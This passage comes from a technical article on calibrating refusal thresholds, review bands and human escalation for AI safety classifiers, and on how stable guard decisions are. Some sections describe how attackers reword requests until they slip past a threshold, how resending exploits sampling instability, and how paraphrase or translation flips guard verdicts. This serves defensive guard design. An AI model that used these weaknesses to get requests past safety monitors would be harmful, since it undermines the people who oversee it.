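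The assumption that new harmless traffic resembles the sample matters more. If 3% of harmless traffic is of a kind missing from the sample, the system might flag all of it, so the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. New kinds of attack can lower the catch rate, but they don't affect this guarantee, which covers only harmless requests.

### A test on email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on a collection of 39,935 emails. The task was to separate phishing and spam from legitimate mail with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The paper set the ordinary thresholds on a validation set and the conformal ones on 2,000 legitimate emails.

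| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary: false positives | Catch rate | Conformal: false positives | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but the two chat models caught less. Bista and colleagues consider GPT-4o's result unusable. The conformal method only changes the threshold, so it can't make a classifier better at separating the two kinds of email.

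The chat models stated their scores as numbers and used only 10 or 11 values, so raising Claude's target from 1% to 5% changed nothing. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't help either, because the threshold still fell between the same two values.

The small number of distinct scores probably also explains why Claude's ordinary threshold missed its target by so much. If it had flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, a rate of 4.0% on 3,911 similar test emails would be almost impossible. More likely, the boundary of the top 1% fell inside a large group of emails with the same score, and the rule flagged the whole group. The conformal rule doesn't flag such ties, and an ordinary rule that treated them the same way might have produced the same threshold.

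A finer score helps more. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, each with some randomness, produced 105 distinct scores. The conformal threshold then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised the catch rate to 80.0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get different treatment on different days.

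Bista and colleagues also tested what happens when the source of legitimate mail changes. They set BERT's threshold on emails from the company Enron and applied it to a public collection called SpamAssassin. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

### Limiting misses with the same method

Conformal risk control extends the idea from false positives to other errors, including misses. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, state the rule for any loss that never falls as the threshold rises:

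(B + sum of the losses on n examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss for one example. For misses, the loss is 1 if the system misses a harmful request and 0 if it catches it, so B is 1. The rule then becomes (1 + misses)/(n + 1) ≤ α. Adding 1 to the misses amounts to assuming that the system will miss the next harmful request. With 199 harmful examples and a limit of 5%, the deployer chooses the highest threshold at which the system misses no more than nine of them.

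Losses can also lie between 0 and 1. A deployer could count a missed request for help with a mass-casualty attack as 1 and a missed insult as 0.05. The rule would then limit only the average loss, so it would have the same weakness as a limit on average cost. Yeh and colleagues extended the method to limit the average loss among the worst cases.

The assumption about new traffic is harder to defend here, since attackers change their wording when a request fails.

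A limit on misses can also conflict with a limit on false positives. With the bell curves used earlier, no threshold can keep misses to 5% and false positives to 0.1%.

### When an ordinary threshold does as well

One option is to set two thresholds and leave the cases between them undecided. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) tested several such rules on synthetic passport photos. Software checked each photo against 14 requirements, such as a neutral expression and no sunglasses. For each requirement, a rule's result could be a pass, a violation or a request for a new photo.

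| Rule | Compliant cases reported as violations | Cases needing a new photo | Violations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned confidence threshold | 2.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Conformal, with a separate threshold for each class | 3.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% |

Both tuned rules raised fewer false alarms than the conformal rule and asked for fewer new photos overall. The conformal rule reported 88% of violations outright, compared with 80% for the tuned rules, which more often responded to a violation by asking for a new photo. On a yes-or-no question, a conformal rule is a pair of thresholds, so a search over thresholds can find settings that work as well or better on a given dataset.

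Unlike the tuned rules, the conformal rule guarantees that, if new photos resemble the sample, it will wrongly rule out "violation" for at most 10% of photos that have one, on average. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova got this guarantee only by calibrating on violations and compliant cases separately. A conformal rule that pooled the two was right in about 90% of all cases, but it kept "violation" as a possible answer for only 37% of the violations of one requirement. Its overall accuracy stayed high because compliant cases were so common. Harmful requests are usually much rarer than these violations were, so pooling them with harmless ones would be even riskier.

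Guarantees that cover many categories at once can be impractical. To be right about all 14 requirements together 90% of the time, the error limit for each requirement had to be about 0.7% instead of 10%, which took at least 139 example violations for each requirement. Most requirements had fewer, so the conformal rule with separate thresholds required a new version of every photo.

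## Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

A deployer who limits false positives to 1%, or misses to 5%, has implicitly judged how much each error matters. With the expected-cost rule, the deployer explicitly states how bad each error is and calculates the threshold from those costs.

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, a wrong refusal costs F and a miss costs M. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × F on average. Answering costs p × M. The system should refuse when refusing costs no more than answering:

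p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. At exactly that probability, answering and refusing have the same expected loss, 0.99 times the loss from one wrong refusal. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they need not be measured in money. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. The threshold applies to the probability of harm in the service's own traffic, so a score calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful has to go through the base-rate correction first.

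*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived this rule for any choice between two classes. There, correct decisions can also have costs or benefits, and the cost of an error is how much worse it is than the correct decision about the same item. All costs must be measured from the same baseline. If a deployer counts a helpful answer as a benefit of 1 and losing that answer to a refusal as a cost of 1, the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless request becomes 2, and the threshold doubles from 1% to about 2%.

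Some guard models have a built-in threshold of 0.5. Elkan proves that retraining can change the probability at which they act. To make a model act at 0.01, its trainers would give each harmless example 1/99 of its usual weight, so that a true probability of 0.01 produces a score of 0.5. But Elkan recommends leaving the training data alone and applying the calculated threshold to the model's probabilities.

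### Costs that differ between requests

Elkan's main example of varying costs is a bank that decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. These figures imply a different threshold for every payment:

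| Size of payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate, and approve a $10 payment with the same chance of fraud. For requests to an AI system, severity takes the place of the amount. With a wrong refusal costing 1:

| Cost of a miss | Refuse if the chance of harm is at least |
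|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The last row matches the one-in-a-million case in Claude's constitution, where one misuse counts as about a million times as bad as one wrong refusal.

No single probability threshold fits all these rows. The rude nickname from the earlier example has a 97% chance of breaking the rules, and the question about growing bacteria has a 2% chance. If a miss costs 2 for the nickname and 10,000 for the bacteria question, the thresholds are 33% and 0.01%, so the system refuses both. A single threshold would have to be 2% or lower to refuse both, and it would then refuse many harmless requests in minor categories.

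The cost of a wrong refusal also varies. If someone urgently needs to know what to do about an overdose, a wrong refusal might cost 20 instead of 1. If a miss still costs 99, the threshold rises from 1% to 20/119, or about 17%.

Neither cost comes with the request, so the system has to estimate both. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) summarises joint work with Bianca Zadrozny in which a model learns to predict the costs of each case as well as its probabilities. When there are several kinds of harm, comparing the expected cost of answering with the expected cost of refusing leads to the severity-weighted sum described earlier.

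The effective threshold can also depend on who is asking. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the cost rule to documents that an AI system retrieves, some of which attackers may have planted. It keeps the costs the same for every document but multiplies the odds of an attack by between 0.25 and 20, depending on how trusted the source is. If a chat service used a factor of 0.25 for verified biologists, a 1% threshold would be equivalent to a 3.9% threshold on their uncorrected scores.

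### Adding a third action

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for handing over uncertain cases in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If every error costs 1 and handing a case over costs c, the system should decide alone only when the probability is below c or above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides alone below 20% and above 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the scores need to be accurate only near the two thresholds.

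Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request (a miss), and F the cost of refusing a harmless one. If a review costs R and always leads to the right decision, answering has a lower expected cost than reviewing when p × M is less than R, and refusing does when (1 − p) × F is less than R. The system should therefore answer when p is below R/M, refuse when p is above 1 − R/F, and send everything in between, called the review band, to review. If a miss costs 100, a wrong refusal 1 and a review 0.2, the review band runs from 0.002 to 0.8.

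The band narrows as reviews become more expensive:

| Cost of a review | Answer below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The range of scores sent for review disappears when a review costs F × M/(F + M), which is 100/101, or just over 0.99. Above that cost, a review is never worthwhile, and the system returns to a single threshold of 1/101.

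The running example shows how much the band can save. With 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the same bell curves as before:

| Rule | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at 0.5 | 100 | 544 | 0 | 54,500 |
| Refuse at 1/101 | 7,300 | 122 | 0 | 19,500 |
| Review from 0.002 to 0.8 | 20 | 54 | 23,500 | 10,100 |

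Replacing the threshold of 0.5 with one based on costs cuts the total cost of errors by almost two-thirds, and adding the review band halves the remainder. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even price per review by dividing the saving on errors by the number of reviews. Here the band reduces the cost of errors by 14,100 compared with the best single threshold, so it would lower the total cost as long as a review costs less than 0.60.

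### Reviewers who make mistakes

The table assumes perfect reviewers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors to the price of a review. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, whatever the case, the price in this example becomes:

0.2 + 0.05 × (100p + (1 − p))

The lower threshold rises only from 0.002 to 0.0026, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to 0.13. Refusing a request with a 50% chance of harm costs 0.5 on average. Reviewing it costs about 2.7, because there is a 2.5% chance that it is harmful and the reviewer lets it through. When misses have a high cost, a fallible reviewer is most useful for saving probably harmless requests from refusal.

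Reviewers may also become less accurate as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves the actions of an AI agent and becomes less reliable with every case the guard escalates. The cost of a review then depends on the thresholds, so the deployer has to choose the thresholds and the workload together. If one person can check 500 requests a day, the band above needs 47 people, and lowering the bottom threshold would send them more requests and could make them less accurate.

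If there are too few reviewers, the deployer should send them the cases where a review has the largest expected saving. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5, but that holds only when both errors are equally bad. With a miss costing 100 and perfect reviewers, a review saves the most at a probability of about 0.01, where it saves 0.79. At 0.5, where the model is least sure, it saves only 0.3.

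All these thresholds assume accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes fitting a separate threshold for each class instead.

### How models decide when to escalate

The cost rule has been tested on tasks such as loan applications, voice commands and IT support. These tests show whether the arithmetic works in practice, but not which costs to use for harmful requests to a chat model. Most of them use the probability that a model's decision is right. If a wrong decision costs W and asking a person costs R, the model should act alone when that probability is at least 1 − R/W.

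*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Small biases matter at extreme thresholds. If a harm score is always one percentage point too low and the threshold is 0.01, the system answers requests with almost a 2% chance of harm. If a miss has a cost of 99, the expected cost of answering such a request is about twice that of refusing it.

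The researchers then measured how eight language models behave when nobody tells them the costs. Each model made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, film ratings and whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, and the model chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person. A line fitted to the results gave the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column converts that accuracy into the costs that would justify it:

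| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

None of these is wrong in itself, since the prompt gave no costs. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would unintentionally treat errors as about a fifth as costly. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

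The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%, but its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

Stating the costs helped some models. When the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 76% of the time, up from 65%, and 87% of the time when it could also reason for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62% to 64%, but reached 79% with reasoning. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, it was right almost every time, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But it had learned to apply the formula, not to estimate its own accuracy, which the prompt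 still supplied. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its choices at this cost ratio were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

### How well the calculated threshold performs

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compared calculated thresholds with fitted ones on commands to a voice assistant. Each model chose one of five descriptions of what the user wanted. Jev, the commercial model discussed earlier as a filter, was well calibrated. If a wrong action counts as much as ten reviews, the calculated threshold is 0.9. With that threshold, Jev's average loss was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per command, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted on 1,000 labelled commands. The calculated threshold needed no labels, and its loss was about 6% higher.

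The threshold that maximised F1 did much worse. It let Jev act on 97% of the commands, 39 of them wrongly, which works out at 0.42 reviews per command.

An open model called Laya was badly overconfident in its multilingual version, and the formula worked poorly with its scores. The costs are again in reviews per command:

| Policy | Wrong action costs 10 | Wrong action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated threshold, original scores | 0.99 | 3.04 |
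| Calculated threshold after temperature scaling | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Send every command to a person | 1 | 1 |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the company would do better to review everything, even after temperature scaling. A single temperature can correct the scores on average but leave errors among the highest scores, where the threshold is.

A fitted threshold isn't always safer at extreme ratios, because it depends on very few errors. For a version of Laya trained on the task, the fitted threshold cost 0.90 at 100 to 1 and the calculated one cost 0.59. Rounding also limits the ratios at which the rule works. If a wrong action cost 1,000 reviews, Jev would have to be 99.9% likely to be right. Its top score of 1.00 would meet that threshold, but 4 of the 728 Portuguese answers with that score were wrong, for an average cost of 5.5 reviews per answer.

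Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applies a cost-based threshold to language models whose stated confidence is almost no guide to whether they are right. The models assigned IT support tickets to one of eight departments, with assumed costs of 0 for a correct choice, 1 for asking a person and 5 for a wrong choice, which puts the break-even probability at 0.80. Gupta tested four models, each with and without examples in the prompt, and corrected their stated confidence with isotonic regression. In seven of the eight set-ups, none of the 1,000 tickets reached 0.80, so the rule sent them all to people. In the eighth, the model handled 19 tickets, all correctly.

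GPT-4o-mini with examples was the extreme case. It stated 100% confidence on every ticket but was right 46% of the time. Isotonic regression changed every score to 0.48, which is close to the model's actual accuracy but can't distinguish one ticket from another. Sending every ticket to people was still the right decision at these costs, since it cost 1 per ticket and acting on every ticket would have cost about 2.7.

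The same problem can have the opposite result in a safety system. Suppose a guard gives every request the base rate of 0.1%, or 0.001, as its harm score. Every score is then below the review band of 0.002 to 0.8, so the system answers everything. Reviewers would receive no escalated cases that might reveal the problem.

Ordinary classifiers trained on about 33,000 tickets did much better in Gupta's study. Thresholds fitted on separate tickets cut their costs by 35.5% to 38.1% compared with never asking a person. Logistic regression did best with a threshold of 0.60, at a cost of 0.472 per ticket. The calculated threshold of 0.80 cost more, at 0.556 per ticket, because the model's scores were uncalibrated.

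### A test on content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the subject of harmful content. They trained a second model to estimate whether a language model's moderation verdict was right, and sent doubtful verdicts to people. They based the cost of a review on the reviewer's hourly pay and the cost of an error on the customers the company would lose, so a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. This error cost leaves out the harm to people who see the content.

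On a set of texts from OpenAI, the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $132 with the best simpler method to $38, but this overstates the saving. The test included 150 errors, which would have cost $127 without any review, or about 85 cents each. Each review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so the 148 reviews alone cost about $80, more than the reported $38.

The formula behind the $38 figure adds the cost of every missed error and subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, so it counts each catch twice. Elkan's fixed baseline prevents this kind of mistake. The published F1 scores imply that about 105 of the 150 errors went to review. The missed errors and the reviews then cost about $118 together, 7% less than no review at all. The second model is still much better than the simpler method, whose full cost is about $207.

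By the paper's own measure, three of the nine language models gained nothing from the second model on a set of short videos. Bachar and colleagues also note that they use fixed costs, although real costs vary with the severity of the content.

### When the costs are guesses

Nobody can say exactly how many wrong refusals are as bad as one missed request for help with a weapon. But every threshold on a calibrated score implies a ratio, even if the person who set it never considered one. In the first table of thresholds for the running example, lowering the threshold from high to middle caught 202 more harmful requests and caused 8,991 more false alarms, or about 45 for each additional catch. Lowering it again caused 999 more for each additional catch. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for anyone who thinks a miss is between 45 and 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

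A rough range for the cost ratio is often enough. For a request with a 3% chance of harm, refusing is the better choice if a miss costs more than 97/3, or about 32, times as much as a wrong refusal. A deployer who is sure that the ratio is above 50 can therefore refuse without settling on a number. If the deployer knows only that the ratio is between 50 and 200, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. In the running example, only about 8,100 of the 1,000,000 daily requests fall in that range, and the other 99% get the same decision at both ends.

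Two of these studies vary the costs in this way. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* leaves the ratio to whoever governs the system and tries values from 1 to 20. Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs for the logistic regression. In 14 of them, the fitted policy beat both acting on every ticket and asking about every ticket. The case for using a threshold was therefore robust, but the threshold itself ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 depending on the costs.

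### When one harm outweighs everything else

If a miss could kill thousands of people, its cost may be far larger than all the others. If it is a billion times the cost of a wrong refusal, the threshold is a one-in-a-billion probability of harm. No classifier's scores are reliable at that level, so in practice the system would refuse every request in the category.

A deployer can instead limit the miss rate first and then make the false-positive rate as low as possible. Neyman-Pearson testing, a standard statistical method, limits the worse error in advance in this way. The best rule still uses a threshold. It flags requests whose score is much more common among harmful texts than among harmless ones, and the threshold is the highest that meets the limit on misses.

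Charalampakos and colleagues prove a similar result for a cheap model that can consult an expensive one. Consulting it more often always costs more, so the best policy is to raise the confidence threshold only until errors fall within the limit. This holds even if the expensive model makes mistakes, in which case consulting it more often can increase errors.

A limit on misses also implies a price. In the running example:

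| Limit on misses | Harmless requests refused per day | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 152 wrong refusals |
| 5% | 24,800 | 563 |
| 1% | 99,900 | 6,580 |

With a limit, nobody has to estimate a probability of one in a billion, but the deployer needs representative harmful examples, and enough of them for the finite-sample guarantees described earlier. If the error cost implied by the limit looks absurdly high or low, the deployer has a reason to revisit the limit.

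The limit has to apply to a Neyman-Pearson error rate. Brom points out that a guarantee about the share of correct decisions among those a system makes alone does not limit such a rate. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, a system that answers everything can meet a guarantee that 99.9% of its answers go to harmless requests, even though its miss rate is 100%.

### When the information is available elsewhere

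Refusing to explain something that anyone can find in a library prevents little harm. The cost of a miss should therefore include only the harm that the answer adds. If the harm costs 10,000 but a refusal would prevent it only 1% of the time, a miss costs 100, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 1%. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour uses a similar test of whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier.

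But the discount applies to both kinds of user. If a student can find the same explanation in a minute, a wrong refusal also does little harm. If that harm falls to 1% of its original value too, from 1 to 0.01, the threshold goes back to 0.01%. Availability elsewhere supports a higher threshold only if it reduces the harm from answering more than the harm from refusing. That could be true of a safety fact that a worried parent needs immediately, but it is less likely for a long technical procedure, where an AI system saves both kinds of user a lot of work.

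The argument is also risky when every company relies on it. If ten companies would all answer, each can say that its own refusal would prevent no harm, although a refusal by all ten might prevent a lot. Information that is public in scattered pieces can also be hard to assemble, so a fair estimate of the added harm compares the full answer with what the user could realistically have put together alone.

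### When attackers respond to the threshold

The rule treats the chance of harm as a fact about the traffic, but attackers can change their requests after a refusal. Suppose each of the 1,000 harmful requests a day comes from a different attacker, who rewords it until one version gets through or the attempts run out. If the attempts are independent and the first success counts as one miss with a cost of 100, the daily costs are:

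| Threshold | 1 attempt | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,900 | 109,500 | 125,900 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 75,100 | 105,800 |
| High | 31,200 | 98,300 | 101,000 |
| No filter | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The middle threshold is the best choice against up to 10 attempts, though its advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Against 30 attempts, all three thresholds cost more than having no filter. This is because nearly every attacker gets past the middle and high thresholds, while the low one refuses 10% of harmless requests. The deployer would gain more from limiting how often someone can retry than from moving the threshold.

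Attackers don't always make a higher threshold better, though. If a miss costs 1,000, the low threshold is clearly the best of the four options against attackers who make 30 attempts, since it still stops about three-quarters of them. Whether attackers raise or lower the best threshold depends on the cost of a miss and on how well the classifier withstands rewording.

A cautious deployer can use a worst-case rule. Testers look for the most damaging strategy attackers could use against each candidate threshold, and the deployer picks the threshold whose worst case has the lowest cost. This can be too pessimistic if few attackers are skilled or persistent. It also leaves out a benefit of strict thresholds, which may lower the base rate by making some attackers give up or go elsewhere. Estimates for harmless users are easier to trust, because these users have no reason to aim for gaps in the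 classifier.

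## Testing how stable decisions are near the threshold

If the refusal threshold is 0.5 and a classifier gives the same request a harm score of 0.49 on one run and 0.51 on the next, the user gets an answer the first time and a refusal the second, even though the scores are nearly identical.

Suppose each run adds random noise to a request's true score, and the noise follows a bell curve. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, two runs disagree half the time. If it is one standard deviation of the noise away, each run falls on the wrong side 16% of the time, so two runs disagree 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or 27%, of the time. Averaging four runs halves the noise, which puts the same request two standard deviations away:

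| Distance from the threshold, in standard deviations of one run's noise | Two single runs disagree | Two averages of four runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.006% |

The share of all traffic that gets different decisions on two runs depends on how many requests score near the threshold:

share that changes ≈ 1.13 × standard deviation of the noise × share of traffic per unit of score

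If 1% of traffic scores between 0.45 and 0.55, the last factor is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. With a noise level of 0.02, about 0.23% of decisions change, or 2,300 in a million requests. If only 0.1% of traffic scores in that range, about 230 in a million change. Averaging four runs only halves the number of changed decisions, because requests very close to the threshold stay unstable.

Error rates don't show how often individual decisions change between runs. In the running example with the middle threshold, suppose the noise is a tenth as wide as the spread of harmless scores. Every run flags about 1% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, but about 3,000 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones get a different decision on the second run. About 15% of the harmless requests flagged on one run would pass on the next.

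Published studies measure flip rates in different ways. If an item has a 5% chance of an unusual decision on each run, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but 20 runs include at least one disagreement 64% of the time. A study that counts any change over many runs will therefore report much higher instability than one that compares pairs of runs.

### Twenty runs of the same request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. The sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely one. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

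| Model | Any change of label in 20 runs | Fewer than 16 of 20 runs agree | Any change in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Any change in 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes were only between a refusal and partial help. With two labels instead of three, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

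Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, compared with 22% of the 118 prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that this reflects uncertainty in the models about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. He assigned the categories by searching for keywords, so their boundaries are rough. With misinformation included, the categories add up to about 132 unstable prompts, slightly more than the about 125 reported for any one model, so some prompts may have been counted in two categories.

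The number of runs an evaluation needs depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three runs at temperature 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. Users can exploit this instability by resending a request, since each attempt samples a new response.

The study measured refusals by small chat models, so its results may not apply to larger models or to a separate classifier that uses a threshold.

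### Noise from the judge

The judge model that labels the answers can also label the same answer differently each time. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts. The judge, which sampled at temperature 1, therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it alone would have changed labels on about 51 of the 876 prompts, equal to more than half of the 81 changes. For Llama, the same check found one inconsistent prompt out of 643.

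Translation can also change a judge's verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of the same answers in English and five other languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Gemma 3 27B gave matching safety verdicts 98.75% of the time. Most of that agreement could arise by chance, because a judge that calls 99% of answers safe at random would agree with itself 98% of the time. Corrected for chance, Gemma's agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On answers to requests about violence and similar harms, the corrected figure was 0.75.

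The judges' ratings also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient. Changing the judge can therefore change a model's measured refusal rate even if its answers stay the same.

### Hardware arithmetic

Answers can vary even at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give slightly different results. Servers process several users' requests in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that batch size can change the order of these additions, so a request's result can depend on what else the server is processing.

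In a test of 10,000 random matrix multiplications, *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) measured small floating-point noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the highest-scoring output never changed. A chat model is more exposed to this noise than a classifier that returns one score, because the noise can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks early in an answer, and that can change everything after it.

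Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes refusals. In three small chat models, batching appeared to change 0.51% of safety labels when responses were scored automatically. One reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

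Kadadekar also reran 55 candidate cases on the same hardware. The label changed in 22 of them with standard software, but in none with software that gives the same result however requests are batched. Across 15 models, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% under automatic scoring. Models whose wording changed most under batching also tended to change their refusals most, so a deployer can first check for unstable wording, which is easier to measure.

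### Rewording

Rewording can move a score much further than rounding does. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which a guard model's harm score rose from 0.02 for "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" to 0.59 for "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". They tested six guards on paraphrases of a chat model's answers, and counted an answer as unstable if any paraphrase crossed the threshold of 0.5. These are the results for the three larger guards:

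| Guard | Original harm score of 0.75 or more | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |

Even answers with high harm scores often crossed the threshold, whereas random noise would cause few changes that far from it. One possible reason is that many of the high scores were false alarms that were triggered by particular words and disappeared when the wording changed. Some groups may also be very small, since Llama Guard's exact figure, 83.33%, could be 5 answers out of 6.

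Not every change was a mistake. The model that checked whether paraphrases kept their meaning had a precision of only 64% when tested against human similarity ratings. In one pair, Llama Guard's harm score rose from 0.50 to 0.98 when "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", which a person could reasonably judge to be more harmful.

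### Translation

The share of parallel texts that get the same label in two languages is a simple measure of consistency, used for example by *MrGuard* (2025). It can't separate the effect of translation from a guard's ordinary noise, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured separately. They tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent wants to take. They translated the user's instruction but kept everything else the same, including the proposed action. As a control, they changed only the spacing of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from those on the original instruction:

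| Guard | Spacing only | Reworded by a person | German | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7 | 14.9 | – | – | – |
| TS-Guard | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Rewording changed gpt-oss-120b's decisions only about two percentage points more often than changing the spacing alone. Without that spacing control, the model would have looked very sensitive to wording. ShieldAgent, one of four guards built specifically for agents, was much more sensitive to language than to spacing.

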